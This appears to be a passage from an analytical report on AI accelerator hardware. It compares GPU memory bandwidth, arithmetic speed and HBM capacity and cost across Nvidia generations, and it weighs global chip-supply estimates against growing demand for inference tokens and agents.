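The figure for the B300's arithmetic speed is an Epoch AI estimate of 2.5 times the H100's, as reported in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). The figure for Rubin follows from the balance point of 758 operations per byte that Tschand and colleagues use.

Over these four years, arithmetic grew about 2.9 times every two years, which matches Micron's figure. Bandwidth grew 2.6 times every two years, faster than Micron's figure, mainly because Nvidia went from five memory stacks per GPU to eight. Bandwidth per stack only about doubled every two years. Nvidia can't keep adding stacks at that rate, because each one has to sit right next to the processor.

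So bandwidth per operation has fallen by about a fifth since the H100, a much smaller decline than Ma and Patterson's figures might suggest.

The ranking of growth rates can also change from one generation to the next. Between the B200 and the B300, 4-bit arithmetic throughput rose by half while memory bandwidth stayed the same. Between the B300 and Rubin, bandwidth grew by a factor of 2.8 and 4-bit throughput by about 2.2.

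Mixing number formats makes the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth look far wider than it is. Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic speed is about 34 times the H100's 16-bit speed, while its bandwidth is 6.6 times the H100's. But a 4-bit weight takes up a quarter as much memory as a 16-bit one, so Rubin can read about 26 times as many weights per second. Relative to arithmetic speed, that is the same decline of about a fifth.

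Memory capacity has clearly grown slowest, and it hardly changed between the B300 and Rubin. Nvidia claims up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt for the same change of generation, far more than the increase in any quantity on the data sheet.

### What a dollar buys

HBM's price per gigabyte rose by a factor of 1.35 from 2023 to 2025, according to Ma and Patterson, whereas computer memory has usually become cheaper over time. HBM's share of the component cost of AI chips also rose, from 52% in 2024 to 63% in 2025.

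Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the larger share of component spending going to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the growing amount of memory on each chip. The four largest US designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

The shortage continued into 2026. By May, all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three, and for the lithography machines to equip them.

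A provider pays for whole systems and not for HBM alone. By Ibarra and colleagues' estimates, a Rubin GPU costs about 1.5 times as much per hour as a GB300. Dividing each hardware gain by that increase gives:

| Quantity | Rubin relative to GB300, per GPU | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 3.3 times | 2.2 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
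| Memory capacity | about 1.0 times | 0.7 times |

A dollar therefore buys about 30% less HBM capacity on Rubin than on GB300, but much more of everything else. This result covers only one generation and depends on one cost estimate.

HBM can become more expensive per gigabyte without making bandwidth more expensive. A gigabyte of Rubin's memory delivers about 2.7 times as many bytes per second as a gigabyte of the B300's, so the price per gigabyte would have to rise by the same factor before bandwidth cost more than it does on the B300.

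Capacity is also the easiest of these quantities to replace with something cheaper. SemiAnalysis notes that providers can keep part of the KV cache on solid-state drives as well as in ordinary memory. WEKA, which sells storage systems, and the cloud company Nebius tested this on eight B300s running DeepSeek V4 Pro. They replayed real coding sessions, 512 at a time, for eight hours per configuration.

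Nexithon Technologies reports that a server generated 3.7 times as many output tokens with a shared pool of solid-state storage for caches as with HBM alone. The share of successful requests that returned a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. Without the extra storage, 60% of the prefill work was for text that the system had processed earlier in the session. The test compares the product with a server that has no second tier for caches, which is a weak baseline because many providers already use ordinary memory for this.

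### Across all the chips shipped

According to Epoch AI, the world's total memory bandwidth grows by a factor of 4.1 a year and its total arithmetic speed by a factor of 3.4. On Nvidia's data sheets, by contrast, arithmetic speed grows faster than memory bandwidth.

Epoch AI estimates total bandwidth by multiplying the number of chips of each type shipped each quarter by that type's bandwidth. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. The total is 68 to 75 million TB/s, equivalent to 20 to 22 million H100s.

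Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4.0 to 4.5 times a year for bandwidth growth. The interval reflects only uncertainty about which version of each chip to assume, so the true uncertainty is wider. For example, the memory specifications of Amazon's and Huawei's chips are estimates. The count leaves out Groq and Cerebras and includes chips that customers have received but not yet installed.

These totals are growing because companies are selling more chips as well as better ones. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of its 2026 fiscal year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip was only about 1.2 times as powerful.

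The average chip cannot have improved in the same way as Nvidia's best GPUs. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth per GPU grew about 1.6 times a year and 8-bit arithmetic about 1.7 times. If the average chip had improved at those rates, the bandwidth total would imply that the number of chips grew 2.6 times a year, but the arithmetic total would imply only 2.0 times, even though both totals are supposed to cover the same chips.

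Part of the explanation is the H200, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but 43% more bandwidth (4.8 TB/s). Nvidia reports sales of the two together, so Epoch AI estimated the split from news reports and company statements. By its estimate, the H200's share of these sales rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025. That shift alone raised the average bandwidth per operation of newly sold H100s and H200s by about a third.

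The H200 moves 2.4 bytes per thousand 8-bit operations, but its successor, the B200, moves only 1.6, slightly less than the original H100.

The measured growth in arithmetic speed also depends on the number format. At 8 bits, a B300 has 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100. When each chip is measured at its fastest format, the B300 has 7.6 times the speed, because it can calculate in 4 bits and the H100 cannot. A worldwide total based on each chip's fastest format would show arithmetic growing much faster.

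The choice of dates may matter even more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about 6 times in 2023. The total has grown by an average of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A trend that includes 2023 will therefore look faster than one that starts later, even for the same chips.

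None of these totals measures communication delay, so they help estimate how many chains the world can run at once but not how quickly a single chain can finish.

### Will arithmetic become the limit?

Epoch AI concludes from the two growth rates that arithmetic will determine the growth of inference capacity in the long term, because a service that needs both resources must eventually run short of the one that grows more slowly. It expects memory bandwidth to remain the limit for some work in the meantime, but which resource is the limit makes little difference in its model, where capacity grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year for both short and long texts.

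The reasoning is sound if the two rates continue, but the change would take years for the workloads that depend most on memory. The ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed grows by a factor of 4.1 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.2, each year. For 32,000-token reasoning chains on Kimi K2.6, each additional user adds about 2.1 times as much memory time as arithmetic time at data-sheet speeds. Closing that gap would take four years, or about eight with Epoch AI's fitted efficiencies.

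There is also good reason to doubt that the rates can continue. If they did, the world's chips would together have 2.5 times as much bandwidth per operation in five years as they have now. Companies would have to buy chips with much more bandwidth per operation than today's, but Rubin has less than the B200.

OpenAI's Jalapeño, by contrast, has about 1.4 times the GB200's bandwidth per 4-bit operation. Even if every company switched to chips with that ratio, the overall ratio would not reach 2.5 times the GB200's. So Epoch AI's two trends probably reflect a change in which chips people bought, and aren't a reliable forecast. If new chips keep roughly today's ratio, the two totals will eventually grow at nearly the same rate.

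### The scarce component

Chip designers can choose a different balance of memory and arithmetic only if they can buy the parts. An AI chip needs HBM stacks, processor dies from the most advanced production lines, and advanced packaging to join the two. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies.

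Most of the other dies go into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. A designer that wants more dies can outbid the makers of those products. HBM has few other buyers to outbid, so increasing its supply requires new factories.

If HBM made up 52% of the four designers' component costs in 2024 and 63% in 2025, their HBM spending rose from about $11 billion to $33 billion. The whole HBM market grew more slowly, from $18 billion to $35 billion according to Micron's estimates, which Epoch AI uses, so the designers' share of it increased.

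Chinese customers had previously bought some of that share. Samsung shipped them an estimated seven million HBM stacks in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls closed off the market. The four designers cannot gain this much share again, because they already buy almost all HBM. Their future purchases can grow only about as fast as HBM production. If the value of that production doubled in 2025 and prices rose, production in gigabytes less than doubled.

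This argument has a gap, because the shortage is in gigabytes of HBM, and a faster generation of memory provides more bandwidth per gigabyte. Switching from B300s to Rubin GPUs could raise the bandwidth of new shipments 2.7-fold without adding gigabytes. But such a switch happens only once per generation, so the shortage limits capacity every year and bandwidth mainly between generations.

Packaging was the tighter constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, but its supply has grown quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does most of this work, could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. As packaging expanded, the four designers' share of TSMC's output fell from nearly all to 80 to 85%.

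All these shares depend on how many chips each designer sold, which Epoch AI estimates from company revenue and assumed prices. An error of a few percentage points would be small compared with the gap between 90% and 12%.

Processor dies may also become scarce. Rubin uses a newer, 3-nanometer production process, and Epoch AI expects AI chips to take a growing share of the most advanced production. If the designers doubled their use of these dies each year from 12% of production, and production stayed the same, they would need all of it in about three years. Production will grow, but arithmetic could still become a serious constraint by about the end of the decade. This possible shortage supports Epoch AI's long-term conclusion better than the two growth rates do.

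### Counting what the chips can serve

Neither total measures how much useful work the chips can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index to estimate this directly. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It models how much of a fixed agent workload each type of chip can serve and expresses the result as a number of GB300s.

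Li then combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. According to Li, worldwide capacity for serving agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times.

The gap is even larger for individual chips. On the index, a GB300 can serve about 25 times as much agent work as an H100, according to Nexithon Technologies. It has only 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed, 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory capacity.

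A chip can improve more than any of its specifications because the weights take up a fixed amount of memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB. After loading Kimi K2.6, which takes 500 GB, it has 17.5 GB per GPU left for users' caches. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 TB, which leaves about 280 GB per GPU. Each GB300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100, but the provider gets 16 times as much cache space per GPU. This illustration doesn't reproduce Epoch AI's method.

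Connecting more GPUs has a similar effect. A GB300 in a 72-GPU rack scores about 1.9 times as high on the index as a B300 in an eight-GPU server, although the two use the same generation of processor. The larger group leaves only about 1.2 times as much cache space per GPU for Kimi K2.6, but about 2.4 times as much for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 times as many weights. The larger group also reads the weights faster.

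The index is therefore strong evidence that arithmetic speed alone is a poor measure of serving capacity. It is weaker evidence about which other quantity matters most, because memory capacity, bandwidth and the links between chips all improved together. The results also come from a model rather than from timed runs on every chip.

Part of the 4.6-fold growth may be hard to repeat. Once most models fit easily on a rack, a larger rack frees little more room for caches. Larger models could use up that room again, and the next generation of racks would then bring another large gain.

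### Supply and demand for tokens

Demand for tokens appears to be growing faster than any of these measures of supply. The number of tokens processed grew about tenfold in a year, according to figures Epoch AI cites from Google and, for all providers, from the research publication Exponential View.

At the end of 2025, the world's GB200s and GB300s could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, depending on prompt length. These GPUs made up about 40% of all AI computing power. Exponential View estimated actual use at about 5 billion tokens per second, probably including input.

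With eight input tokens for each output token, 5 billion tokens would include about 560 million output tokens. The GPUs could have supplied 36 times as many output tokens at that prompt length. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the surplus would disappear in a little over three years, in early 2029.

Demand from programmers could use up the supply much sooner. Epoch AI based its estimate on reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day, and that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it that heavily, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The supply is 500 million output tokens per second when each request has 128,000 tokens of input, which is already within that range.

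That supply figure is too low for coding agents because it assumes that every request starts with a new prompt. If the provider reads all of the input from a stored cache, the same rack model gives about 1.4 billion output tokens per second, even without speculative decoding, and the limit would change from arithmetic to memory bandwidth. Real agents would fall between these figures, depending on how often the cache is still available.

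The growth rates are uncertain too. Token counts combine tokens from small, cheap models with those from large ones, and prices fell during the period. A service that replaces a large model with a small one that generates more text may need less hardware even though its token count rises. Epoch AI still considered a shortage likely, especially for agents with long texts, and expected higher prices for the largest models.

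Building chips faster would be difficult. Companies are already spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and other capital goods, and Epoch AI writes that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

### How many agents the memory could run

A later Epoch AI estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), points toward a possible surplus. Li and Bye started with projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027, because HBM limits how many AI chips companies can make. They calculated how many GB300-equivalent GPUs these shipments could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each GPU could run at once.

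With today's most capable models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so this is roughly 33 to 170 million agents running at once. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. This compares only hours, and an agent may do more or less in an hour than a person.

The estimate is close to an upper bound for these models because it assumes that all the hardware runs agents. Developers also need chips for training and research, and delays in building data centers could leave some chips idle.

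Li and Bye then assumed that only 20% of the hardware would serve paying customers. At current prices, those customers would have to spend $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year to keep that share busy. The revenue of leading developers has recently grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Demand would have to grow even faster, or prices would have to fall.

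This conflicts less with the earlier warning of a shortage than it seems to. Tokens grew about tenfold a year and revenue about fivefold, so the average revenue per token roughly halved each year. Customers may want far more tokens if prices fall. Whether providers run short of hardware therefore depends on their prices as well as on the number of chips.

The estimate also depends heavily on the model. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same memory supply could run about 1.9 billion agents at once, 11 to 57 times as many as with the most capable models. Hardware growth at last year's rate of 4.6 times a year would take about one and a half to two and a half years to provide the same increase.
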